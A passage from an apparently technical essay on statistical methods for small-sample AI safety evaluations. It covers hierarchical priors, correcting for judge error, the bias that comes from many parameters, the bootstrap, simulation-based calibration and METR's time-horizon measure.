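Suppose instead that the evaluator has only three tasks, with 0, 3 and 6 failures in ten runs each. The overall share is still 30%, but the result has a probability of about 0.11% whether r is 0.1 or 0.5. The data therefore favour neither value, and the choice between them depends on the prior. If r is 0.1, the 30 runs give as much information as about 16 independent ones, and the interval for the average rate is about 13% to 55%. If r is 0.5, they give as much as five or six, and the interval is about 8% to 69%. More runs on the three tasks would measure each task's rate better, but three rates would still give a poor estimate of how much rates vary between tasks.

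An evaluator with few tasks should therefore choose this prior deliberately, report results for both a small and a large spread, and avoid software defaults whose meaning is unclear. Priors that nearly rule out large differences are particularly risky because they make the interval too narrow.

In *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) give an example in which a strong prior determines the conclusion. Two models take three tests with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Model A answers half the questions on each test correctly. Model B does the same on the two large tests but gets 115 out of 200 on the small one. The bootstrap interval for A minus B, averaged over the three tests, is −5.9 to +1.0 percentage points, which includes zero. A hierarchical model gives −2.1 to −0.3, which excludes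 zero, so Longjohn and colleagues conclude that B is better. This is correct, because they generated B's results with a 2.5-point advantage on the small test.

But the prior for each model carries the weight of about 4,000 questions, roughly 20 times the weight of the data from the small test, and its mean is 52.5% for B and 50% for A. If B had scored 100 out of 200, the same as A, its estimated advantage would still have been more than one percentage point, and the interval would still have excluded zero. The example does show how prior knowledge can reduce noise in a small task's result, but it also shows that a hierarchical analysis can find a difference between two models with identical scores, which a reader would not discover without checking the priors.

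### HiBayES and the evidence for hierarchical models

AISI developed software for hierarchical analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for evaluations with complicated structures and few results, including those with fewer than 20 data points, and works through three examples.

The first analysis estimates how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet performs at coding and reasoning, using 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts Claude's accuracy at 47% for coding (44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). An average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. HiBayES instead places overall performance midway between the two domains, with an interval that spans both. Whether that is better depends on what is being estimated, but the wide interval is appropriate because results in two domains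 provide little evidence about performance in a third.

With more than a thousand questions in a domain, pooling changes the intervals very little. For the coding questions, the ordinary 95% interval is 44% to 50%, almost the same as the one Luettgau and colleagues report. They point out that their intervals for each domain are wider than the ordinary standard errors, but a 95% interval is always about twice as wide as a range of one standard error either side.

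Another example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks from the same two domains. GPT-4o was ahead on two of the benchmarks in ordinary t-tests, and HiBayES gave similar differences. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, the HiBayES intervals were 34% to 40% for Claude and 47% to 53% for GPT-4o.

The remaining example is the closest to a frontier safety evaluation. Four models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test of AI agents, usually with ten repeats per task, giving 11,650 results. On most tasks, a model either passed every time or failed every time, so r was probably high and the repeats added little information about other tasks. An ordinary binomial model fits such data badly. Luettgau and colleagues found that a *beta-binomial* model, which allows for variation in success rates that its other terms don't explain, predicted the results better, and they recommend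 it for evaluations of agents. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, and it helped o1 except on the hardest tasks.

Their priors need checking before anyone reuses them on scarce data. For the spread between domains, they used a *half-normal* prior, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero, with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds. This puts 95% of the probability on spreads below 0.2, which is only about four percentage points around a rate of 30%. The first example had thousands of questions, which could override this prior, but ten runs could not. With a spread of 0.2 and an average failure rate of 30%, a task that failed in all ten runs would get an estimated failure rate of about 36%. For individual GAIA tasks, they used a wider scale of 0.5.

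HiBayES also treats two models as equivalent if one model's credible interval lies entirely within the other's. Evaluators should avoid this rule. Suppose one model fails in 3 of 10 runs and another in 90 of 200. Under uniform priors, their intervals are 11% to 61% and 38% to 52%, so the models would count as equivalent, although ten runs are far too few to show that. To claim equivalence, an evaluator should state the largest difference that would be unimportant and calculate the probability that the true difference is smaller.

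In their clustered-question experiment, Bowyer and colleagues tested whether the intervals contain the true rate as often as they should, which none of the three examples does. They drew an average success rate from a uniform distribution and a value of d from an exponential distribution with mean 1, then generated each task's rate and its results. These distributions make tasks differ a great deal, with r above 0.5 in 63% of cases. They compared ordinary, clustered and bootstrap intervals, the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, and Bayesian intervals with and without clusters.

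Only the clustered Bayesian model achieved the right coverage at all sample sizes. The Wilson interval, which did well for independent runs, failed here because it ignores the clusters. The clustered standard error accounts for them, but its coverage was also too low with small samples. It relies on a normal approximation and needs enough tasks to estimate the variation between them.

The clustered Bayesian model had an advantage because its priors were the distributions that generated the data, which guarantees correct average coverage, as in the simulation with independent runs. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the other methods but weaker evidence for the Bayesian one. Bowyer and colleagues also repeated their check with mismatched priors on clustered data and reached the same general conclusion. With 20 tasks, the best default is a clustered Bayesian model with a wide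 prior on the spread. An evaluator without the software can use the effective sample size in a Wilson formula. With three tasks, it is safer to report each task separately and make no precise claim about the average.

### When pooling hides the dangerous task

Partial pooling reduces the average error of the estimates across tasks, but a safety evaluator may care much more about the worst task. Suppose a model never fails on 19 tasks and fails in 3 of 10 runs on a twentieth, which tests whether it will sabotage its own monitoring. The average failure rate is 1.5%. If the common distribution has r = 0.01, partial pooling lowers the estimate for the sabotage task from 30% to 4%, and the evaluator could mistake a real danger for noise.

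Shrinkage is sometimes right, because the worst of many results is often bad luck. If all 20 tasks had a true failure rate of 10%, there would be a 77% chance that at least one of them showed three or more failures in ten runs. Luck is an unlikely explanation here, because if every task had a failure rate of 1.5%, the chance of seeing three or more failures on any of them would be below 1%. A model that estimated the spread between tasks from these data would put r at about 0.23 and the failure rate on the sabotage task at 23%. The shrinkage to 4% comes from assuming beforehand that the tasks are nearly alike.

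An evaluator can protect against this in several ways:

- **Show the separate results.** A table with each task's count and its own interval takes little space.
- **Pool only similar tasks.** Results on coding puzzles say little about sabotage, so the tasks should not share a common distribution just because they ran in the same week. The evaluator should choose the groups before seeing the results.
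- **Let a task be an exception.** Give each task a 90% chance of belonging to the common distribution and a 10% chance of having a uniform prior of its own. With r = 0.01 for the common distribution, the sabotage task's chance of being an exception rises from 10% to 90% after the test, and its estimate is 30% instead of 4%. The other tasks stay at about 1.4%.
- **Estimate what the decision needs.** If one dangerous capability is enough to stop a release, the evaluator should report the probability that any task's failure rate exceeds the limit. The average rate does not answer that question.
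- **Run the suspicious task again.** Fresh runs are free of the selection that made the original result look extreme. Another 40 would usually show whether the rate is closer to 4% or 30%.

The 10% in the exception model is a judgement, but the result is not very sensitive to it. Even with 2%, the sabotage task would have a 62% chance of being an exception after the test.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

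The calculations have also assumed that the judge counts every failure correctly. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of true failures that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of other runs that it leaves unflagged. If the true failure rate is θ, the flagged rate is

flagged rate = θ × sensitivity + (1−θ) × (1−specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

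Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 3% of runs. The true rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01/0.88, or 1.1%. About two thirds of the flags are false alarms, although the judge classifies about 98% of runs correctly. When failures are rare, a small error rate on the many harmless runs can produce more flags than the failures do.

The formula gives a negative rate if the judge flags fewer runs than its false-alarm rate predicts. This can easily happen by chance, and it means the data are compatible with no failures. The formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity plus specificity is close to 1, because the judge then does little better than flagging runs at random.

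Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a *validation set*, a collection of runs whose correct labels they know. Suppose the judge flags 30 of 1,000 independent runs. In the validation set, it caught 18 of 20 failures and wrongly flagged 2 of 100 harmless runs. With uniform priors on the unknown rates, the intervals are approximately:

| Assumption about the judge | 95% interval for the failure rate |
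|---|---|
| It makes no mistakes | 2.1% to 4.3% |
| Sensitivity is exactly 90% and specificity exactly 98% | 0.2% to 2.6% |
| Sensitivity and specificity come from the validation set | 0.1% to 3.6% |

The interval widens mainly because 2 false alarms in 100 runs are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.6% to 7%. At 3% or more, false alarms alone would explain all the flags. To calculate the last row, a computer draws a false-alarm rate, a sensitivity and a flagged rate from their posteriors, discards draws in which the false-alarm rate exceeds the flagged rate, and applies the formula to the rest. (A small extra weight for draws with low sensitivity makes the calculation exact.)

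When failures are rare, people can read all 30 flagged transcripts and remove the false alarms. Finding the failures that the judge missed is much harder. If people also read a random sample of 100 of the 970 unflagged transcripts and find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate among unflagged runs is still about 3% by the rule of three, which is higher than the estimated failure rate itself. Evaluators can measure the judge's sensitivity more efficiently by testing it on known failures from older models or on staged ones, but a new model may fail in subtler ways that the judge catches less often.

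The hierarchical model can also include judge error. The evaluator replaces each task's failure rate in the first layer with the flagged rate from the formula, and uses the validation results to set priors for sensitivity and specificity. This still assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every task. If the judge wrongly flags one kind of harmless output every time, a task that produces that output in every run will look dangerous.

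### Small samples scored by AI judges

Changing the judge can change the result considerably. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had AI models from seven providers score the same calls on several measures. On average, only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the calls, although the share was 74% for sentiment. The rest came from differences between the judges, from their differing interpretations of particular calls and from noise. Averaging several judges may help, but it can't remove a bias they share.

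Researchers often check an AI judge by measuring its agreement with people and, if agreement is high, analyse its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo, whose evalstats software appeared in September 2026, shows that this is unsafe. He simulated comparisons with no real difference and counted how often a standard test found one. On yes-or-no results, a biased judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which researchers often call "almost perfect" agreement, still produced false findings about 37% of the time, compared with the intended 5%. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, but it does not show whether the disagreements favour one of the models. For ratings on a scale, the risk of false findings was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90.

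Evalstats corrects for an AI judge's errors with *prediction-powered inference*. People label a random sample of the runs that the judge has scored. The software then takes the judge's average score over all the runs and adds the average difference between the two sets of scores in the sample (human minus judge). Suppose the judge flags 30% of 1,000 runs as failures. If it flags nine runs in a sample of 30 and people find six failures, the basic corrected rate is 20%. Evalstats also gives the judge's scores less weight when they predict the human labels poorly.

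The effective sample size depends on the number of human labels h, the total number of runs N, and the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the human ones:

h/(1 − ρ²(1 − h/N))

With 30 human labels, 1,000 judged runs and ρ² = 0.4, the estimate is as precise as one from 49 human labels alone. If ρ² is 0.8, it is as precise as one from 134. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or condition under comparison, and his software's minimum of 15 observations applies to these labels too. He advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using the judge below about 0.2. Evaluators must also choose the runs for human labelling at random and keep them separate from the transcripts used to improve the judge's instructions.

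In one of his demonstrations, which uses synthetic data, a developer tests whether new writing instructions improve an AI tool's feedback. The judge's agreement with human labels is 0.83, but it prefers long answers, and the new instructions make answers shorter. On 60 transcripts, the raw scores show no clear difference (−0.08 points out of 25, interval −1.15 to +0.98). After correction with 15 human labels per version, the estimated improvement is 1.43 points (interval 0.53 to 2.32), close to the true improvement of 1.5 points.

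The method is less suited to rare failures. If 1.1% of runs are failures, a random sample of 30 runs has a 72% chance of containing none, and a sample without failures can't be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity. The judge may also agree with people on all 30 labels, in which case the correction treats the judge as perfect. To avoid this false certainty, Arawjo suggests adding two artificial runs to the labelled sample for each condition, one with a false alarm and one with a missed failure.

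Evalstats also can't yet combine the judge correction with repeated runs, and Arawjo has left validating its methods for repeated runs to later work. An evaluator with 20 tasks, ten runs on each and an AI judge therefore needs a hierarchical model that includes judge error. Having people read all 200 transcripts may be cheaper than validating the judge.

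## Checking large-sample approximations when a model has many parameters

A hierarchical model for 20 tasks and an imperfect judge has at least 24 unknown parameters: 20 task failure rates, the mean and spread of those rates, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If each task has ten runs, there are only 200 results from which to estimate all of them. Software will usually fit such a model and print an interval for every parameter, but many of those intervals come from large-sample approximations, which need a lot of data for each parameter and not just a large total.

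### Results per parameter

A statistical model that compares several AI models can easily have many parameters, since it may include an ability for each AI model, a difficulty for each task, and further effects for prompts and judges. If N AI models attempt J tasks once each, there are N×J results. *Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis* (2020), a review of methods for scoring tests, compares this count with a number of parameters that grows like N+J. In the simplest case the exact number is N+J−1, because only differences between abilities and difficulties affect the results.

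| Design | Results | Parameters | Results per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 AI models, 300 tasks, one run each | 600 | 301 | 2.0 |
| 4 AI models, 40 tasks, one run each | 160 | 43 | 3.7 |
| 4 AI models, 400 tasks, one run each | 1,600 | 403 | 4.0 |
| 4 AI models, 40 tasks, five runs each | 800 | 43 | 18.6 |
| 40 AI models, 40 tasks, one run each | 1,600 | 79 | 20.3 |

Increasing the number of tasks from 40 to 400 hardly changes the last column, because each new task adds its own difficulty parameter to estimate. Adding more runs per task or more AI models does change it.

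*Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models* (2017) derives a rule of thumb that when a model with q parameters is fitted to n results, the bias of a maximum-likelihood estimate is of the order of q/n. Standard errors shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, so if q is fixed, the bias soon becomes too small to matter. But if q grows in proportion to n, the bias can stay the same while the standard error goes to zero, and the confidence interval then narrows around the wrong value.

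### When every task brings its own parameter

The classic example comes from Neyman and Scott (1948), *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations*. An instrument measures each of many objects a few times, and the goal is to estimate how noisy the instrument is. Neyman and Scott called the noise level a *structural* parameter, which affects all the data, and each object's true value an *incidental* parameter, which affects only that object's few measurements.

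An AI judge that scores every transcript twice fits this description. Suppose its scores x₁ and x₂ for a transcript vary around that transcript's own mean with variance σ². Maximum likelihood estimates the mean by (x₁+x₂)/2, so each score lies (x₁−x₂)/2 away from it, in one direction or the other. The estimated variance for the transcript is the average of the two squared distances:

(x₁−x₂)²/4

The difference x₁−x₂ has mean zero and variance 2σ², so this quantity averages 2σ²/4, or σ²/2. Adding thousands of transcripts only brings the overall estimate closer to σ²/2. If the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the estimated standard deviation settles at about 1.4, which makes the judge look more reliable than it is.

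With m scores per transcript, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance tends to (m−1)/m times the true value, or 90% of it when m is ten. Dividing by m−1 instead of m removes the bias. Neyman and Scott knew this but called it beside the point, because they wanted to show that maximum likelihood, applied automatically, can go wrong no matter how much data is collected. *Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model* (2013) attributes the problem to the model instead. It argues that σ² is defined as variation around an object's mean, which two observations can never determine, so the problem is ill-defined and no method should be trusted on it. On either view, an evaluator needs to replace or correct a fit that gives every transcript its own free mean.

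The same thing happens with yes-or-no results, where it affects a very common comparison. In the *Rasch model*, which comes from educational testing, the log-odds of a failure equal the AI model's ability minus the task's difficulty. Suppose two AI models attempt 300 hacking tasks once each, and a break-in counts as a failure. Only the newer model breaks in on 55 tasks, only the older one does on 25, and the results match on the other 220. If the newer model's log-odds are higher by δ on every task, then on tasks where exactly one model breaks in, the odds that it was the newer one are e^δ. The observed odds are 55/25, so the estimated odds ratio is 2.2 and δ is about 0.79.

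*Joint maximum likelihood* estimates δ and all 300 difficulties together, and gives a different answer. The 220 tasks with matching results drop out because their best-fitting difficulties are infinite. On each of the other 80, one of the two runs was a break-in, so the best-fitting difficulty is midway between the two models' abilities, δ/2 below the newer model's. The newer model's fitted chance of breaking in on these tasks has to match the observed 55/80, which has log-odds of 0.79, so δ/2 = 0.79 and δ = 1.58.

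| Estimate of the odds ratio | 300 tasks | 3,000 tasks, same proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Joint maximum likelihood | 4.8 (2.5 to 9.5) | 4.8 (3.9 to 6.0) |
| Using only the tasks where results differ | 2.2 (1.4 to 3.5) | 2.2 (1.9 to 2.6) |

Erling Andersen proved in 1973 that when many students answer two exam questions, the joint estimate of the difference in the questions' difficulty converges to twice the true difference. Here, AI models take the place of the questions. With K models, the joint estimate overstates the differences between them by a factor of roughly K/(K−1), which is still about 11% too large with ten models. Multiplying the estimated differences by (K−1)/K is a common correction. This correction is exact for K = 2, and simulations support it for larger K.

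Joint maximum likelihood estimates converge to the true values if the numbers of AI models and tasks both grow without limit. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) proves this even when each test-taker attempts only a small random share of the items. This result is little help to a team comparing two models. Having similar numbers of models and tasks doesn't guarantee a good interval either. *probitfe and logitfe* (2016), which describes software for economists with the same kind of two-way data, warns that the bias can still be large relative to the standard error, and that intervals can miss the true value far too often even in large samples.

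*Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) describes two usual ways to handle many incidental parameters. *Conditional maximum likelihood* conditions on each test-taker's total score, so that the abilities cancel. With tasks in the role of test-takers, it conditions on the number of break-ins per task, which gives the second row of the table. This method makes no assumption about how difficulties vary, but it discards the tasks on which the AI models agree and can't produce a failure rate for either model. The other method treats the incidental parameters as draws from a common normal distribution, as a GLMM does for task difficulties. It uses all the results and can produce failure rates, but it assumes the shape of that distribution.

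### Logistic regression with many features

Evaluators may also want to know which conditions make failures more likely, such as internet access, a larger computing budget or a particular style of prompt. *Logistic regression* models the log-odds of a failure as a sum of effects, one for each condition. Textbooks often suggest that five or ten results per condition are enough.

Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, tested that advice with 4,000 simulated results and 800 features. The estimated effects were about 1.5 times too large. For features with no effect at all, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 4.75, while classical theory gives 2.66. The standard errors that the statistical package R printed for one such feature never reached 4.5 in 10,000 repetitions. The likelihood-ratio test, the usual check on whether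 a feature matters, also went wrong, and more so at strict thresholds:

| Intended rate of false findings | Actual rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10.8% |
| 1% | 3.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.63% |

An evaluator who screens dozens of features at a strict threshold would therefore get several times as many false findings as intended.

Exaggerated effects push predicted probabilities towards 0 and 100%. If the true failure rate under some conditions is 12%, the log-odds are about −2. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 gives −3, so the model would typically predict a failure rate of under 5%. In a safety evaluation, this error makes uncommon failures look rarer than they are. With ten results per feature instead of five, the estimated effects were still 17% too large.

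Beyond a certain number of features, no finite estimate exists, because some combination of features perfectly separates the failures from the other runs. With many runs and no real effects, this happens once there are fewer than two runs per feature. When real effects are strong, it happens with fewer features. In a small evaluation, one feature can be enough. If a model fails in all five runs with internet access and in none of the five without it, the estimated effect of access is infinite.

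Sur and Candès also derive how the estimates and the test should behave when the number of features is a fixed share of the number of results. Their rescaled test gave false findings 5.03% of the time with 4,000 results and 400 features. The rescaling depends on the overall strength of the effects, which they estimate by shrinking the data set until perfect separation appears. Their theorems assume independent, normally distributed features, although simulations with genetic-style features taking the values 0, 1 and 2 gave similar results. Task labels look quite different, because each run belongs to exactly one task and a task's label is therefore zero in nearly all the data. The factor of 1.5 is therefore a warning about designs with few results per feature, and is not a suitable correction for evaluators' own estimates.

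### Bootstraps that come out too narrow or too wide

Someone who distrusts a formula may instead use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, tested its two standard versions on linear regression, which suits numerical scores rather than yes-or-no results. They simulated 500 results with varying numbers of features and checked the interval for a single effect.

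The *residual bootstrap* fits the regression, collects the leftover errors, and creates new data by adding randomly chosen errors to the fitted values. With 150 features, its 95% intervals missed the true effect 10–15% of the time, and with 250 features about 20% of the time. The regression had fitted part of the noise, so the leftover errors were too small. With q features and n observations, their variance is about 1−q/n times the true error variance, or only half of it with 250 features.

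The *pairs bootstrap* redraws whole results, each with its features, and errs in the other direction, making intervals too wide. With 250 features, its intervals almost never missed the true value but were about 80% wider than necessary. A resample of 500 results contains only about 316 different ones, because some appear more than once. Estimates of 250 effects are much less precise with 316 distinct results than with 500, so the refitted estimates vary more than the original would. Above roughly 316 features, the refit usually has no unique solution. The *jackknife*, which leaves out one result at a time, also overstates the variance, by a factor of 1/(1−q/n), which is two with 250 features.

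For ordinary least squares, rescaling the residuals repairs the residual bootstrap, but the standard rescaling did not help for regression methods designed to resist outliers. El Karoui and Purdom propose better procedures, but these depend on assumptions about how the features arose, which people usually use a bootstrap to avoid. In a companion paper, *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions* (2016), they find that the bootstrap works when a few directions dominate the data and is untrustworthy otherwise. An evaluator who reports a bootstrap interval from a regression with many effects can't assume that the interval errs on the wide side, because whether it is too wide or too narrow depends on the version of the bootstrap.

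### Credible intervals and normal approximations

Bayesian methods have related problems. When the number of parameters stays fixed, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that the coverage of credible intervals approaches the right level as data accumulate. *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters* (Freedman, 1999) shows how this fails in an example with an infinite list of unknown quantities. Each quantity is observed with independent normal noise, and the normal prior is concentrated more tightly around zero for quantities further down the list.

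The theorem still holds for any fixed, finite number of these quantities, but it fails for the total squared distance between the whole list and its estimate. Over repeated studies of one true list, this distance has a smaller spread than the posterior implies. As data accumulate, its centre also keeps moving above and below the posterior's centre, by arbitrarily large multiples of that spread. This happens for almost every list drawn from the prior. A 95% credible set based on the total distance can therefore have coverage far from 95%, even though the estimates converge to the truth.

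The coverage is still correct when averaged over all the lists that the prior could generate. The failure concerns the one true list, so it matters to anyone who wants guarantees for a particular AI model. Freedman extends the warning to models with a large but finite number of parameters, where the data outweigh the prior only if there are many results per parameter. He advises those who want frequentist coverage to calculate it for the problem at hand.

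Another problem arises when software replaces the posterior with a simpler curve. The *Laplace approximation* finds the posterior's peak and puts a normal distribution there with the same curvature. It is fast but can be inaccurate even with one parameter. With a uniform prior and 50 runs without a failure, the exact 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.05% to 7%. A Laplace approximation on the log-odds scale gives 0.3% to 12%, because the true posterior has a long tail towards zero that a symmetric curve can't match. A model with a separate parameter for each task may contain dozens of posteriors with this shape.

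The approximation needs more data as the number of parameters, q, grows. Katsevich (2023), in *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem via a new Laplace*, proves that the posterior is close to normal if n is much larger than q², up to a factor that depends on the model. The best earlier condition required n to be much larger than q³. Katsevich's result covers generalized linear models, which include logistic regression. For 24 parameters, q² is 576 and q³ is 13,824, so 200 runs satisfy neither condition. The approximation may still be good, because the q² condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

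The prior can still matter even when a normal approximation to the posterior is accurate. *Finite samples inference and critical dimension for stochastically linear models* (2022) derives such an approximation for models with many parameters, and its centre and spread both depend on the prior, unlike in the classical theorem.

### Flat priors that add up to a strong opinion

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 50 tasks, runs each once and sees no failures. To stay neutral, the evaluator puts a separate uniform prior on each task's failure rate. Every posterior is then Beta(1, 2), with a mean of one third, so the estimated average failure rate is 33%. The uncertainties largely cancel in the average, so the 95% interval is only 27% to 40%.

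A failure rate of 33% on every task is implausible, because it would make the chance of 50 clean runs about one in 600 million. Assuming instead that all the tasks share a single failure rate, with a uniform prior on that rate, gives an estimate of 1.9% from the same data, with an interval from 0.05% to 7%.

A uniform prior on one task's failure rate is vague, but the average of 50 independent uniform rates almost certainly lies near the middle of the scale. Before the test, the evaluator had therefore unknowingly assumed, with 95% probability, that the average failure rate was between 42% and 58%. Each prior counts as two runs, so together they count as 100, twice the amount of data. Adding tasks narrows the interval without improving the estimate. With one clean run on each of 5,000 tasks, the estimate is still 33%, and the interval shrinks to about 33% to 34%. More runs on each task improve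 the estimate, but slowly. Ten clean runs on each of the 50 tasks bring it down to 8%, whereas a model with one failure rate shared by all tasks gives 0.2%.

One crude way to avoid this problem is to assume that all tasks are equally dangerous. A hierarchical model is better because it lets the rates differ and puts the uniform prior on their mean. With only one run per task, the probability of each result depends only on that mean, so the estimate for tasks of this kind is 1.9% however much the tasks vary.

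The flat priors exaggerate the danger in the 50-task example, but they understate it when an attack is a chain of steps. Suppose an attack requires ten steps, and the evaluator puts an independent uniform prior on the chance that the model completes each one. The prior mean for the whole attack is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, and the prior gives only a 2% chance that the attack works more than 1% of the time. The same approach would have given a prior mean of 1 in 4.3 billion for AISI's 32-step range The Last Ones, which Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

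Data on individual steps only partly overcome a prior that treats the steps as independent. Suppose each of ten steps has its own completion rate with a uniform prior, and the model completes each step in five tries out of five. Each posterior mean is then 6/7, and the estimate for the whole chain is (6/7)^10, or 21%. If all the steps instead share one completion rate with a uniform prior, the estimate for the chain is 1/11 before the data and 84% after. Both estimates use the same data, so the gap between 21% and 84% comes entirely from the prior. Neither assumption is quite right, because a model that is good at one step is probably better than average at the others but not equally good at all of them.

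The remedy is to choose priors by what they imply for the quantity being reported. An evaluator who wants a prior mean of 50% for success on the ten-step attack, and treats the steps as independent, needs a prior of about Beta(14, 1) on each step. That prior has a mean of 93%, which would look far too confident to anyone who examined a single step. Evaluators can catch both mistakes with a prior predictive simulation. Under separate uniform priors, a simulated test of 50 tasks has about 25 failures, and a test with no failures occurs about once in 10^15 tests.

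### Checking a method on simulated evaluations

Most of this evidence comes from theorems and simulations about idealised data, in papers that used no results from AI evaluations. The doubled difference between two AI models and the combined flat priors apply directly to AI evaluations, because they follow from how the analysis is set up. The numbers for logistic regression and the bootstrap are specific to particular kinds of features. Two papers come closer to practice, but Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered standard errors only on simulated tasks, and Luettgau and colleagues, who used real agent results, did not study how errors grow with the number of parameters. Evaluators therefore have good reason to test their method on artificial data with the same layout as their own.

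The quickest check is to simulate data from the fitted model and refit it. In the comparison of two AI models, joint maximum likelihood gave δ = 1.58. The evaluator generates a few hundred artificial data sets from that fit, so that the true value is 1.58, and analyses each one in the same way. The new estimates centre on about 3.2, twice the true value, so the method probably doubled δ in the original analysis too. The same simulations show how often the 95% intervals contain the value that generated the data. With 200 data sets, a correct method should miss about ten times, give or take six, so 200 are enough to detect a true miss rate of 15% but not one of 6%.

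For Bayesian methods, *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) sets out a more thorough procedure, which works as follows:

1. Draw a full set of parameter values from the prior.
2. Simulate an evaluation with those values, using the real numbers of tasks, runs and judges.
3. Fit the model exactly as for the real data, and take 99 independent draws from the posterior.
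4. Count how many of the 99 draws lie below the true value from step 1.
5. Repeat the whole cycle several hundred times.

If the computation is correct, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely. Too many counts near both ends indicate that the computed posterior is too narrow, too many in the middle that it is too wide, and too many at one end that it is biased. If a posterior had the right centre but half the right standard deviation, for example, the true value would fall outside its 95% interval about a third of the time.

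The check has to be repeated on many simulated data sets. As *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out, even a perfect 95% interval misses the true value in one simulation out of 20, so a single simulation proves little. If one fit takes five minutes, 500 fits take nearly two days on a single processor, though they can run in parallel. This is a small effort compared with running an evaluation like Zero Energy.

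The result also depends on which quantities the evaluator checks, a problem that *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) examines. An approximation may get each task's failure rate right but ignore the correlations between them, which makes its interval for the average rate wrong. Only a check on the average would reveal this. The evaluator should check every quantity that will appear in the report, such as the average failure rate and the rate on the worst task.

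Simulation-based calibration tests whether the software computes the posterior correctly. It cannot detect a bad prior, which needs its own check, because it draws the true values from the same prior that the analysis uses. The 50-task analysis with separate uniform priors, which gave the estimate of 33%, would therefore pass.

A method that works well on typical data from the prior can still work badly on the observed data. With a wide prior, most simulated evaluations contain many failures, while the real one may contain none. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) draw the parameter values from the posterior instead of the prior, simulate further data, refit to the real and simulated data together, and check the counts as before. This version is more relevant for a test with few or no failures. One of their three case studies is a simple multilevel model, which is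 close to what an evaluator with several tasks would fit.

### What to change when a check fails

If the Laplace approximation causes the problem, the evaluator can sample from the full posterior instead. The standard method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, takes a long random walk through the possible parameter values and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It doesn't assume that the posterior is normal, and for 24 parameters and 200 runs it usually takes only minutes on an ordinary computer, so there is little reason to use the Laplace approximation. But the result still depends on the priors, and with separate uniform priors on 50 tasks, even accurate sampling would give 33%.

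When there are too few results per parameter, the model needs fewer free parameters. Treating task difficulties as draws from a common distribution reduces the number, and the same method works for prompts and judges if there are more than a handful of each. With only two or three judges, the prior on how much they vary needs as much care as it does with three tasks.

A frequentist evaluator can use conditional likelihood, a bias correction or a *penalised* estimate, which is found by subtracting a penalty for large effects from the measure of fit and then maximising the result. Penalties and limits on the size of effects keep estimates finite when a model fails every time or never. In the internet access example, one group failed in all five runs and the other in none. Adding half a failure and half a clean run to each group changes the odds ratio from infinity to 121, with an approximate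 95% interval from 2 to about 7,000. The ten runs suggest that access matters, but the figure of 121 depends heavily on the added half-runs, so the evaluator should report the raw counts beside it.

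## Working near the limit of a test suite: METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons avoid the problem of too many parameters because the statistical model behind them has only two for each AI model. The *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR has since used it to help judge whether new models could automate AI research. The measure is least reliable for the most capable AI models, because they can now complete most of METR's tasks and there are few long ones left to test the limit of their ability.

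### From 228 tasks to one number

The suite that METR used from January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores each run as a success or a failure.

To find a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this method gave no usable time for 29% of the tasks, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times.

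If a task takes people time t, the statistical model gives the AI model's chance of success as

1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, h is 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6.

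For each AI model, METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable. It weights each task by 1/√(family size), so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four single-task families.

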